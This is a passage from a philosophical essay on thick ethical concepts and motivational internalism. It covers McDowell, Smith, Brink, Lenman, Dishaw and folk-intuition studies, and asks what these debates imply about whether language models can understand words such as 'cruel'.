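Such a test would be fairly easy to write. Researchers could invent an island where it is wrong to repaint a boat that washes ashore, because families recognise missing sailors' boats by their colours. Someone who understands this reason should see that it no longer applies once the whole crew has come home safely, and that removing the boat's nameplate would be just as wrong, though nobody has mentioned nameplates. Because the custom is made up, a model could not simply recall the answers. To pass, it would have to give both the right verdict and the right reason in each new case.

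## Using words such as "cruel" without sharing the outlook behind them

The reason for the islanders' rule about boats is easy to explain to a stranger. Words such as "cruel" are harder to explain. Most people can tell a cruel joke from a harmless one, but few could state a rule for doing so.

"Cruel" expresses a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. "Wrong" expresses a thin concept, which evaluates an act but tells us almost nothing else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "selfish". Not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish person has to put themselves ahead of others in some way.

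The terms "thick" and "thin" come from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that thick concepts guide action and also depend on how the world is. A. W. Moore's *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (2003) gives the example of infidelity. The accusation normally gives people reasons to act, but it is mistaken if the accused never went back on any agreement.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone with no idea why anybody cares about morality could not learn to use thick words such as "cruel". If these words were just labels for kinds of behaviour, such a person could learn much of our moral vocabulary as a birdwatcher learns the names of birds.

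### McDowell's argument

McDowell's opponents included Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, they held that someone who applies a thick word to a thing says that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and expresses approval or disapproval of it for having them. "Cruel" might then mean "causes great suffering", with disapproval added.

Applied to this word, McDowell's argument runs as follows:

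1. Suppose "cruel" splits into a neutral description that fits all and only the cruel acts, plus an attitude towards them. Then an outsider could learn which acts people call cruel, and go on correctly to new cases, without any understanding of why people object to cruelty.
2. No outsider could do that.
3. So "cruel" does not split in this way.

Two examples from Hilary Putnam, which Elstein and Hurka (2009) discuss in *From thick to thin*, show why the second premise is plausible. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. And someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. If we used the description "causes great suffering" to identify cruelty, we would get both cases wrong. We could add conditions to the description, but it is hard to know which ones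 to add without already knowing what cruelty is.

Philosophers call the underlying idea shapelessness. It holds that cruel acts have nothing in common that a person could pick out in neutral terms. If this is true, a list of cruel acts would look random to someone who didn't understand what was bad about them, and memorising the list wouldn't help them recognise a new one.

Shapelessness means that there is no neutral pattern, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has found one. People used the word "water" correctly for thousands of years before chemists discovered H2O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neutral pattern might similarly fit an evaluative word without being part of its meaning. Our failure to state such a pattern for "cruel" is therefore only modest evidence that there isn't one. Neural networks regularly learn patterns that nobody can put into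 words, which makes the second premise look riskier than it did in 1981.

The argument may also work better for some words than for others. Philippa Foot thought that anything that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude. This seems to give the outsider a formula for using the word, but they would still have to recognise a lack of respect. If that depends on what people think they owe one another, the formula is not entirely neutral.

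### Putting evaluation inside the description

Separabilists are philosophers who think the description and the evaluation in a thick concept can be separated. Elstein and Hurka are separabilists, but they agree with McDowell that an outsider couldn't apply the important thick words without making any evaluations. They think his argument defeats only the simplest way of splitting a concept, in which the description alone determines which cases the concept covers.

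In Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage, for example, an act is courageous if it is good because someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because they were protecting Greek civilisation. Someone who risks death rather than give a robber a nickel is foolhardy. To tell these cases apart, we have to judge what is worth dying for, so an outsider who ignored all questions of value could not do it, as McDowell says. Yet the analysis uses only ordinary descriptions and thin words such as "good".

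They treat cruelty similarly, as causing some evil because one wants it or is indifferent to it. This account classifies both of Putnam's examples correctly, because the surgeons neither wanted the pain they caused nor were indifferent to it, and the waste of a great talent is an evil even if it doesn't hurt.

On their view, the descriptive meaning of other thick words determines only roughly what they apply to, and the speaker's evaluation settles the exact boundary. Suppose someone chooses 10 units of happiness for themselves over 11 for other people. A strict impartialist will call this selfish. Someone who thinks we may favour ourselves a little will not, but would call it selfish to choose 10 units over 1,000 for others. The two people mean the same thing by "selfish" and disagree about how much self-preference is wrong.

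A defender of McDowell could reply that we can't identify the goals that matter for courage unless we already understand courage. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible. The Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth preserving, and Greece would have been worth preserving even if no war had come.

That seems right about courage, but cruelty is harder to analyze. A surgeon who had learned to shut out patients' screams might be indifferent to their pain, in one sense, without being cruel. The analysis has to specify the right kind of indifference, and it isn't clear that anyone could do that without relying on the concept of cruelty. Elstein and Hurka do describe their analyses as sketches.

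Simon Blackburn wants to separate description from evaluation for a different reason, so that we can criticise thick concepts. He says that people who call grown women "cute" are responding to an infantile, unthreatening manner with admiration, desire or envy. To object, we need to be able to distinguish the manner from the admiration. His opponents can answer that this criticism needs only a rough description of what "cute" refers to. We can say that admiring an adult for that sort of manner is inappropriate, even if no neutral description fits the word exactly.

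McDowell and his most careful critics agree that nobody can apply "courageous" to new cases without keeping track of what is valuable, or at least of what the people who use the word think is valuable. This agreement matters more than their dispute for understanding what an outsider can do.

### Following an outlook without sharing it

Keeping track of what other people value doesn't require valuing it oneself. McDowell's argument allows for an outsider who doesn't share a community's admiration for certain acts, and is directed instead at an outsider who doesn't try to understand that admiration.

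Williams thought an anthropologist could occupy the position in between. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates this with the word "chaste". An anthropologist who lives among people with a strict sexual morality has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of calling someone chaste. She imagines accepting that point, at least to anticipate how they will use the word. She can do this well and still think their morality is nonsense. She resembles the better-informed version of Hart's observer, who knows what a rule means to the people who accept it.

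Moore compares the anthropologist's position to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that cats have four legs uses the word "cats", while someone who says that "cats" has four letters only mentions it. Similarly, the anthropologist can recognise that the villagers are right, by the standards of their own concept, to call a woman chaste, but she doesn't call the woman chaste herself.

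People who object to the outlook behind "chaste" are often reluctant even to say that someone *isn't* chaste, or to ask whether they are, because both seem to imply that chastity is good. A person can therefore express a moral outlook by refusing to use a word as well as by using it.

Moore went on to distinguish engaged from disengaged uses of a concept. Queloz and Cueni, in *Left Wittgensteinianism*, trace the distinction to Moore's *Maxims and thick ethical concepts* (2006) and to later work by Goldie. They say that people use a concept in an engaged way when they let the reasons it provides guide their thoughts and actions. An engaged user of "cruel" treats the cruelty of a joke as a reason not to tell it. A disengaged user understands that reason and knows which jokes it applies to, but doesn't live by it. Moore's example is the Jewish Sabbath. A person who isn't Jewish can learn what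 counts as breaking the Sabbath, and what keeping it means to those who observe it, then go to work as usual on Saturday.

The distinction between engaged and disengaged grasp of a concept is the most explicit version of the contrast between internal and external grasp. Disengaged grasp is external because the person doesn't use the concept to decide what to do, but it involves much more than knowing what will make people angry. It also varies by concept, so the same person might be an engaged user of "cruel" and a disengaged user of "blasphemous".

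People can go from an engaged grasp of a concept to a disengaged one without applying it less accurately. Someone who loses their faith may still know exactly what would count as blasphemy, and might score the same as before on a test of which remarks are blasphemous. So we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a language model's grasp of "cruel" is engaged or disengaged.

### Graff's argument about artificial systems

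In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) doubts that machines will reliably reach even that accuracy. Graff draws on McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum for the idea of moral sensitivity, a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how.

All four philosophers deny that a set of rules could replace this skill. McDowell holds that any moral code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Nussbaum gives the example of friendship, where what someone owes a friend can depend on a history unique to that friendship. She compares moral sensitivity to playing jazz, and Hampshire compares it to translation. Wiggins treats the skill as a kind of know-how, which a person can have without being able to put it into words.

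Graff imagines a healthcare robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should alert his family depends on what they are like and whether he can still decide for himself. Programmers could add a rule about families who show appropriate concern, but they would need further rules for recognising it, because people show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and many other things.

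This is a good argument against robots that follow a fixed list of rules, but language models are neural networks, which learn from examples. Graff accepts that a neural network can be much more flexible than any list. Elstein and Hurka also point out that whether morality can be codified is a separate issue from McDowell's argument about splitting thick concepts. If no rules can capture morality, that applies to "wrong" as much as to "cruel".

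Graff's case against neural networks is instead about how they learn. Any finite set of examples is consistent with countless ways of handling new cases, as Ludwig Wittgenstein stressed. People mostly handle new cases in the same way because they share what he called a form of life, which includes their biology, their upbringing, and their sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and which things are alike. Networks share none of this, so they may generalise in ways that people would find absurd. Suppose the robot learns to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread. It may also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when shops begin to sell it, because it has learned to respond to the shape of a loaf rather than to the harm from gluten.

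Graff considers the reply that more training data would solve the problem, as it largely has for generating text. Graff answers that moral situations are harder to turn into training examples, because they involve sights, sounds and shared memories, and that new technology keeps changing them. Graff concedes that a network could do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but thinks we could not know this in advance. With people, we also rely on the reasons they give, their tone, and how they respond to correction. We can learn from these signs only because we share a form of life with the people who show them.

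Some of this no longer fits the systems people use. Graff describes training in which a network receives a bare label, such as "this act is wrong", and says we can't ask a network to imagine another person's point of view. But language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, plead, and reproach one another, and anyone can ask a chatbot how the patient would feel. In Anthropic's experiments, examples with ethical deliberation worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone, which suggests that this difference in training is important. A current model given a description of the robot's patient would very probably identify gluten-free bread as harmless to him.

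The point about signs is stronger. When a person says "I see what you mean" after a correction, we expect them to do better next time. A model can produce the same sentence whether or not the correction will affect its later behaviour. This is a reason to test models more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that testing can't work. Researchers can run a model through thousands of variations of the patient's situation, which they couldn't do with a nurse. The tests that buried moral facts among irrelevant ones are a start, and the models that did worse than people on them showed the kind of weakness Graff predicts.

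Graff argues that full moral competence is out of reach for foreseeable technology. Semler concluded, more cautiously, that existing models lacked moral understanding, which leaves more room for later models to be different.

### What a model's correct use of "cruel" would show

If a language model applied "cruel" correctly to a long series of new cases, that would not show that McDowell was wrong, even if the model had no moral outlook. McDowell's outsider makes no attempt to understand why people object to cruelty, whereas the model would have learned the word from text full of people objecting to cruelty and saying why, not from neutral descriptions.

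The model may in one sense have absorbed the outlook behind "cruel", but its training text contains many conflicting outlooks. If the same model could apply "lewd" as a strict Victorian would and "dishonourable" as a duellist would, it could not be living by all of them. It might also use "cruel" skilfully without living by the outlook behind it.

Sceptics could plausibly explain a model's success on ordinary cases by saying that people have called so many acts cruel in print that nearly every new case resembles an old one. Followers of McDowell can't explain success on unusual cases this way. They hold that cruel acts share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms, and if that is right, neutral resemblances to old cases won't reliably lead to the right answer. A model that kept getting unusual cases right would have to be using evaluative similarities, such as what the victim lost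 and whether anyone cared.

These explanations lead us to expect different things from the model elsewhere:

| Why the model applies "cruel" correctly | What else we should expect |
|---|---|
| Cruel acts share a neutral pattern | A model trained on text without any praise or blame could also learn the word |
| The text records enough similar cases | The model does worse with rare words and with cases unlike those in print |
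| The model has a disengaged grasp | It can work out how people with different values would apply a thick word |
| The model has an engaged grasp | It also avoids cruelty in tasks where nobody has mentioned it |

The first prediction would test McDowell's argument directly, but it would be very hard to check. Researchers would have to remove more than words such as "cruel" and "kind", because protests, apologies and expressions of gratitude also reveal what people value. They might have to remove every story about human beings.

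Delphi's contradictory verdicts on torturing a cat bear on the second, since we would expect them from a system that links "cruel" to familiar phrases. But Delphi is too old to provide much evidence about current models.

More recent work suggests that models do more than match phrases. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave models a description and asked for the word it defines. After a few examples, the models reliably inferred the right concept. Changing a description's word order affected their answers, which suggests that they were combining the words and not just reacting to each one. But the study was about concepts in general, not thick ones, and finding the word for a definition is much easier than applying it to real situations. A model could match "indifferent to the suffering it causes" to "cruel" and still misjudge Putnam's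 surgeons.

An example from Elstein and Hurka would make a good test of disengaged grasp. A woman sacrifices her career to make a symbolic protest against something her company has done, knowing it will change nothing. People who value symbolic acts in themselves may call her courageous, while people who care only about results will call her foolhardy. Researchers could describe a town that holds one of these views, without using either word, and ask a model what the townspeople would call her, then repeat the test with the other view. A model that relied on familiar stories would probably answer "courageous" both times, because writers usually admire protesters. To answer correctly for both towns, a model would have to do what Williams's anthropologist does. Its answers would not show whether it thought the protest was worth making.

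## Whether understanding that an act is wrong requires being moved by it

Many philosophers think there is a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, shows why with a story like this one. Shortly before the polls close, you persuade a friend that he morally ought to vote. He thanks you for settling the question and heads home to bed. When you ask whether he is going to vote first, he says he knows he ought to, but doesn't see why that gives him any motive. Most of us would doubt that you had really persuaded him.

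C and D in the shop story may differ in a similar way. Both conclude that the assistant should return the 45, but only D is sure to want to. Motivational internalists hold that if C had no motivation at all to return it, either C wouldn't really think keeping it was wrong or C would be in some abnormal state. Externalists think C could sincerely think keeping it was wrong, be clear-headed, and still have no motivation to return it.

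### How tight the link might be

Internalists think the link holds because of what moral judgement is, and not just because most people happen to care about morality. They disagree about how tight it is. Here is what each view implies about an assistant who judges that it would be wrong to keep the money:

| View | What must also be true of the assistant | Whom the view rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | Has enough motivation to give the money back | Anyone who makes the judgement and keeps the money anyway |
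| Weak internalism | Has at least some motivation to give it back | Anyone who makes the judgement and is wholly indifferent |
| Rationality-conditioned internalism | Has at least some motivation, or is practically irrational | Anyone who makes the judgement and is both rational and indifferent |
| Externalism | Nothing further | Nobody |

Strong internalism is almost certainly false, because people often do things they think are wrong. Lenman defends the weak version, and he counts even a desire to have a desire, or a desire about other people, as motivation. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong might swear constantly but teach their children not to, or vote for "the No Swearing Party". An assistant who pockets the 45 but would hate to see her daughter do the same is not indifferent either. A true amoralist would have to lack all such motives, so many people who look like amoralists are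 not.

Depression is harder for the weak version to explain. A depressed person may think she ought to visit a sick friend but feel no inclination to go. Lenman answers that she surely at least wants to want to go, and that if she doesn't, she is just a temporary amoralist, who poses no new problem.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), instead restricts the claim to rational people. Someone who judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational, and Smith counts depression, addiction and weakness of will as forms of irrationality. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues point out in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (2011) that a condition like this can easily make internalism empty. If "irrational" just meant "in a state that blocks motivation", the claim would be only that people are motivated unless something stops them from being motivated.

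Smith avoids this by explaining what the irrationality consists in. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, sets out the steps:

1. If it is right to do something, there is a reason to do it.
2. There is a reason for you to do something if you would want to do it were you fully rational, meaning well informed and with desires that fit together.
3. So if you judge that returning the money is right, you believe that you would want to return it if you were fully rational.
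4. If you don't want to return it, your desires conflict with your own belief about what you would rationally want.

On this account, an indifferent C would be incoherent, though not necessarily insincere. Strandberg doubts Smith has shown that such coherence can make moral judgements both objective and motivating for rational people. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still holds that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected, but says that the earlier book's route to its theory of value is a dead end. He also allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he assumed.

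Philosophers usually bring other commitments to this dispute. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, describes three attractive claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts, they motivate the people who make them, and motivation requires a desire distinct from any belief. A. J. Ayer rejected the first claim, Philippa Foot the second, and John McDowell the third. Someone who wants to keep the first and third therefore has a motive to find the amoralist believable.

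### Brink's amoralist

David Brink made the best-known case for externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He argued that internalism is false because we can conceive of someone who sincerely judges that certain acts are wrong and doesn't care at all, and such a person would be impossible if internalism were true. Brink also thought that some actual people are like this.

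Internalists often reply, following Hare, that the amoralist makes only inverted-commas judgements, reporting what other people call wrong. Brink thought this failed to take the amoralist seriously, because we can imagine someone who regards a demand as truly moral, not just conventional, but still feels no inclination to comply.

Lenman objects that this assumes what Brink needs to prove. Whether such a person is really conceivable depends on what moral judgements are, which is the point in dispute. A person can also seem to imagine something impossible. For example, someone who doesn't know Euclid's proof might think they can imagine a largest prime number.

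Externalists can add that an amoralist might disagree with everyone around her. If she thinks eating meat is wrong in a town where nobody else does, she can hardly be reporting local opinion, as the inverted-commas explanation suggests. Lenman replies that she may just be applying the town's principles better than the town does. If her views were wildly different from everyone else's, that explanation would fail, but then it would be hard to see what she was talking about. If someone said that his own gods were "a gang of malevolent tadpoles", we would understand this as a strange religion, but we would not know what to make of it as an interpretation of St Paul. An amoralist's odd moral views would be harder to make sense of than a committed person's, because they would not show in how she lived.

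This is a good challenge, but externalists have an answer that Lenman doesn't consider. We can also tell what someone is talking about from the reasons they give. Suppose the amoralist says eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, applies the same reasoning to fish and leather, and drops the objection for lab-grown meat. She seems to be talking about morality, even if she eats meat herself. The abilities on Hills's list could give her words their meaning without motivation.

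### Colour words without sight

Smith replies to Brink with a comparison to colour. A woman blind from birth wears an instrument that lets her feel on her skin how surfaces reflect light. She applies "red" and "green" as reliably as sighted people do, and in response to the same properties of objects. Some philosophers would say she has mastered colour words, while others would say that fully grasping "red" requires being able to see red things.

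Both sides accept that she is reliable, so her reliability can't settle this disagreement. Similarly, internalists can accept that an amoralist applies "wrong" to all the acts that are wrong and still deny that she has mastered the word. Smith concludes that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail".

This comparison with colour defeats any argument that infers real moral judgement from correct use of "wrong" alone, but it doesn't support internalism. The woman in the colour case doesn't know what red looks like, and internalists need to name something comparable that the amoralist fails to grasp. If they can name only the amoralist's lack of motivation, they are restating their view.

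Bromwich tries to make the point without relying on anything special about morality, using an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can identify sofas as well as anyone, but he doesn't understand what a sofa is. He has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them.

Albert shows his lack of understanding by saying strange things about sofas, whereas an amoralist may say only sensible things about morality. Bromwich accepts this difference, since the example has to show only that correct application isn't enough for understanding. The example does show this, but a careful externalist would not claim that correct application is enough. B can identify wrong acts, explain what makes them wrong and deal with new cases, while Albert couldn't do the equivalent for sofas.

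The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists have the burden of proof. In her example, Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger at no risk to himself. He agrees that he is morally obliged to, but says he can't be bothered, and he never shows any regret. He might be insincere, he might have a faint motive that something else outweighs, or he might mean what he says and not care. Svavarsdóttir thinks internalists have the burden of proof because they have to reject the last explanation before they look at the evidence.

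Bromwich responds by imagining that Patrick has a twin, Patricia, who agrees that she has the obligation and does help. Internalists can say that her judgement necessarily moved her, or that it moved her together with a separate desire to be moral. Externalists have to reject the first explanation, so the burden seems to shift to them.

The two cases aren't quite parallel. Externalists can accept that Patricia's judgement moved her and deny only that it had to, which nothing she does could settle. In Patrick's case, internalists reject an account of what is actually happening in his mind. Svavarsdóttir's argument therefore keeps some force, but internalists could meet the burden with a convincing account of moral judgement on which Patrick can't be making one.

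### Caring about rightness as such

Smith also has an argument against externalism that doesn't depend on intuitions about amoralists. It starts from the fact that when good, strong-willed people change their moral views, their motivation reliably changes too. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, gives the example of a lifelong libertarian voter who becomes convinced by a friend that it is right to vote for the social democrats instead, and starts wanting to. Smith's argument is about why the voter's motivation changes.

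If the link between judgement and motivation is contingent, your change of mind doesn't guarantee any new desire. Your old desire to support the libertarians can't explain why you changed your vote, since it would have kept you voting for them. Smith thinks the externalist has to say that you already wanted to do whatever is right and have now learned what that is.

Philosophers call a desire to do whatever turns out to be right a *de dicto* desire. Wanting to do particular things that are in fact right, such as helping a friend, is a *de re* desire. Smith thinks good people have *de re* desires. In his view, a man who saves his wife instead of a stranger only because he thinks it is right cares about rightness when he should care about his wife. Smith calls this moral fetishism and argues that externalism implies that all good people are guilty of it.

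In the shop, this would mean an assistant returns the money only because returning it is right, with no direct concern for the customer.

Lillehammer points out that the man saving his wife hasn't changed his mind about anything. The example therefore doesn't show what should move a person who has, which was the case that supposedly needed the *de dicto* desire. Several other examples suggest that a desire to do what is right can be admirable:

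- A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets a charming man at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she turns down an affair because it would be wrong.
- A father discovers that his son is a murderer who will be executed if the police find out. He reports his son because he thinks it is right. Nobody should require him to want his son's death for its own sake.
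- Someone comes to believe that morality requires them to sacrifice everything they have. We could forgive them for being moved at first only by the thought that it is right.

Externalists can also accept that good people care about others directly. Lillehammer notes that experience of war might teach someone to care about suffering for its own sake, and that a new moral belief can directly cause a new desire. Externalists deny only that a person is always irrational when a new moral belief doesn't cause such a desire. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* similarly suggests that a virtuous person can want to do whatever turns out to be right and also care directly about justice.

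Lillehammer then makes the charge of fetishism against Smith. Suppose someone comes to believe that abortion is wrong even when both mother and child will otherwise die. By Smith's principle, they would be irrational if they had no motivation to act on this belief. Lillehammer thinks that being moved by your own moral judgements, however terrible they are, is also a kind of fetishism.

These replies seem to defeat Smith's argument. He is right that the reliability of good people needs explaining, but the explanation could be a mixture of direct concern, upbringing and a standing wish to do right, which could vary from person to person. Even if his argument worked, it would have limited relevance to understanding, because it is about good people. It would not rule out someone who was not good but understood perfectly well why keeping the 45 was wrong.

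### A planet of indifferent scientists

Lenman thinks the amoralist seems possible only because we picture her among people who care about morality. He therefore asks us to imagine a planet called Amorality, where nobody does. Its universities have morality departments, whose "moral scientists" are much better than we are at discovering which acts are right and wrong. They find the subject fascinating and record their results carefully, but the planet's inhabitants treat morality like a refined branch of astrophysics and never act on the results.

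Lenman calls this story preposterous and argues that externalists can't explain why. If anyone can know the moral facts and ignore them, a whole planet of such people should be unusual but intelligible. Internalists have the simple explanation that moral reflection is a way of criticising our own desires and actions, so if it never affects the scientists' desires or actions, we can't say what they are doing when they engage in it. They can't all be making inverted-commas judgements either, according to Lenman's regress argument.

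Brink, an externalist, suggests in reply that moral facts may be facts about something like human flourishing, which people can hardly help caring about. If so, the planet is hard to imagine because its inhabitants would be so unlike us. Lenman answers that to the extent this makes the planet absurd, it should make a single amoralist absurd too, which Brink can't accept.

That doesn't follow if human nature consists of strong tendencies. We can easily imagine a parent who doesn't care about his children, but a human society in which no parent ever had would be close to incredible. Brink could likewise accept that a lone amoralist is possible and find a whole planet of them close to incredible. Lenman's better point is that the planet seems unintelligible, not just psychologically unlikely, because we don't know what would make the subject its scientists study *morality*.

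Even if Lenman is right about that, the story may support only a weaker form of internalism. Björklund and colleagues describe deferred internalism, which says that a person's moral judgement must either come with some motivation or be suitably connected to other moral judgements that do. Those might be her own earlier judgements or those of people around her. If someone devoted her life to service and later stopped caring about anyone, we can naturally say that she still thinks a life of service is good. It is harder to say this of someone who has never cared about anybody.

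If moral judgement requires motivation only in the surrounding community, a lone amoralist can make real moral judgements, though a whole planet of amoralists could not. This version of internalism might allow a language model to make moral judgements without any motivation of its own, since it learned its moral vocabulary from people who mostly cared about morality. But the model would also have to be connected to their moral practice in the right way, and it isn't clear what that would take.

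### From judging to understanding

None of these arguments is directly about understanding. Hills holds that understanding why an act is wrong requires judging that it is wrong. If that is right and weak internalism is true, a wholly indifferent person can't understand why keeping the money is wrong. But this would not show that motivation is part of the understanding.

An analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan, which Björklund and colleagues discuss, helps explain why. In Tresan's example, an object counts as a planet only if it orbits a star. This requirement comes from how we use the word, not from anything inside the object. If a passing star knocked a planet out of its orbit, the object would no longer count as a planet, though its rock and iron would be unchanged. Perhaps a belief similarly counts as a moral judgement only if motivation accompanies it. An indifferent B could then have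 the same belief as D, give the same explanation and deal equally well with new cases. B's belief would not count as a moral judgement, but it is hard to see what B would have failed to grasp.

Other internalists do think the amoralist fails to grasp something. On a view that Björklund and colleagues trace to McDowell and others, a morally perceptive person is moved by what they see, so indifference is a sign of imperfect perception. This view makes motivation a test of understanding, but its defenders still need to explain what B can't see, just as Smith needs to explain what the amoralist can't grasp.

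With Smith's restriction to rational people, internalism allows understanding without motivation in more cases. A depressed assistant could judge that keeping the money was wrong, and understand why, without any wish to return it. Externalism allows it in still more cases, but it doesn't imply that B understands everything. An externalist about judgement could hold that understanding is more demanding than judgement and requires motivation. Dishaw mentions that Callahan and Howard argue from cases like that of the hedge fund manager that moral understanding includes a motivational component.

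Bromwich notices that the two sides in the debate tend to assume different things about understanding. Externalists credit the amoralist with understanding because she applies "wrong" correctly, while internalists think that if she understood her own judgement, it would move her. The case of the amoralist therefore can't settle the debate. We need a reason, independent of either side's position, to accept one view of understanding over the other.

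### The hedge fund manager behind the counter

Dishaw offers such a reason and reaches a position between the two. The hedge fund manager accepts that raising the price of a medicine would be wrong and can explain why, but concludes that he should raise it anyway. Dishaw allows that he has the kind of abilities Hills describes, including giving correct verdicts and explanations for a wide range of similar cases.

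The same gap appears in a simpler example, where the fact being explained isn't a moral one. Nutro, a selfish nutritionist, can explain in great detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill, but it doesn't occur to him that her illness is a reason to look after her. He can work out what caused her illness but not what he should do about it.

Dishaw concludes that moral understanding includes grasping how a consideration bears on what to do. This requires being aware of the consideration, regarding it as important, and being disposed to use it correctly when deliberating. Suppose you are in bed on Sunday morning when a removal van reminds you that you promised to help a friend move, and you start wondering what to wear. You understand how the promise bears on what to do, even if you have no idea why promises bind us. Dishaw agrees on this point with Sliwa, whose example is someone named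 Julie who does the right thing but can't explain why.

This kind of understanding doesn't require the correct verdict either. A journalist about to leave for a war zone concludes that she should lie to her family about it to spare them worry, and we can suppose she is mistaken. Her colleague Xavier knows why it is usually wrong to cause people anxiety, but gives his parents' anxiety no weight. The journalist seems to understand her situation better than Xavier understands his, because she gives weight both to the dishonesty and to her family's fears. On Hills's account, she can't understand why lying is right, because lying isn't right in this case.

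We can test the objection that the manager understands everything and just lacks motivation by putting B, C and D behind the counter. Suppose that neither B nor C feels any wish to return the 45:

| | Explains why keeping it is wrong | Concludes "I should return it" | Wants to return it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, reasoning like the manager | Yes | No | No |
| C, without motivation | Yes | Yes | No |
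| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B and C are both missing the same motivation, but they give opposite answers when asked what they should do. C regards keeping the money as a failure by C's own standards, while B sees nothing to regret. This is an important difference, and there would be none if the objection were right.

We can also give B the missing motivation. Suppose B feels sorry for the customer and hands back the money, but still thinks keeping it would have been sensible. B may even resolve to be tougher next time. B still doesn't treat the wrongness of keeping the money as a reason to return it, so B's original failing can't have been just a lack of motivation.

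An internalist could reply that C as described is impossible. If judging "I should return it" necessarily brings motivation, then C must have some, and B and C differ partly in motivation after all. Dishaw's weak-willed manager, who raises the price against his own judgement, doesn't rule this out, because he could still have a slight wish not to raise it. Dishaw also describes a self-destructive manager who wants to do exactly what he thinks he shouldn't, but an internalist could say that he too has a weaker, opposing wish. The dispute over whether judging an act wrong requires motivation therefore also arises for judgements about what one should do.

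This reply would make motivation inseparable from C's conclusion, but the objection that B understands everything would still fail, because B would not have drawn that conclusion. Philosophers who deny that wrongness gives everyone a reason to refrain pose a more serious challenge. Dishaw answers that morality by its nature provides reasons, since the rights and interests of other people give strong reasons to every moral agent. Smith's argument starts from a similar claim, but Lillehammer thinks that some people may have no reason to act on their moral judgements.

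However, Dishaw's position doesn't require any particular view of motivation. This is an advantage for language models, because researchers could investigate whether a model uses moral considerations in reaching decisions without first establishing whether it wants anything.

### What ordinary people say about amoralists

Philosophers' intuitions about amoralists may reflect their theories, so some researchers have asked non-philosophers. Shaun Nichols described John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for money, to 26 undergraduates. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When asked whether John "really understands" that it is wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith's version of internalism.

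Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students, 50% did. They also point out that the story doesn't rule out John having some motivation to avoid hurting people, so even a weak internalist could credit him with moral judgement. They add that people who want to blame a killer may be reluctant to say that he didn't understand what he was doing.

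In 2013, Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund, who both also worked on the 2014 study, had instead asked people whether it *could* be the case that someone thinks she is morally required to do something but has no motivation to do it. Björnsson and colleagues point out that people may take "could" to mean "is likely enough, given what we know", whereas internalism is about what is possible at all. The earlier stories may also have allowed readers to assume that the person had some motivation.

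The new study describes Anna, who lacks compassion and empathy and is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not choosing it is a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she has no impulse to choose it. Taking the left phone would cost her nothing extra, so she can't have a weak moral motive that self-interest outweighs.

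The researchers asked one group whether Anna *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, and 76% said yes. In separate groups, only 46% said that she *believes* it is wrong, and 49% that she *herself thinks* so. The gap between understanding and belief also appeared among American students (50% and 34%). In a Swedish sample, 62% said that Anna understands it is wrong and 32% that she herself thinks so.

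Björnsson and colleagues then changed Anna's story in several ways. Each percentage below comes from a separate group of between 33 and 88 people:

| What the story says about Anna | She understands it is wrong | She believes it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers the other phone, struggles with the choice and later feels guilty | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
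| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| Nothing explains her indifference | 55% | 36% |
| She calls acts wrong only because most other people do | 51% | 45% |

The top row shows that people were paying attention, because both sides in the debate should credit Anna with moral judgement when she feels guilty. People were more willing to credit an indifferent Anna with belief when the story explained her indifference, especially when the cause was listlessness. Björnsson and colleagues think this fits a form of internalism that allows exceptions in unusual conditions. But an externalist could say that people treat indifference as evidence of insincerity unless they have another explanation for it.

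The case in the bottom row tests the inverted-commas reply. In it, Anna only copies other people's use of "wrong", and 45% attributed belief to her. Björnsson and colleagues therefore suspect that many of the 46% who attributed belief to the unempathetic Anna were also thinking of copied judgements. They conclude that most people probably have an internalist understanding of moral belief.

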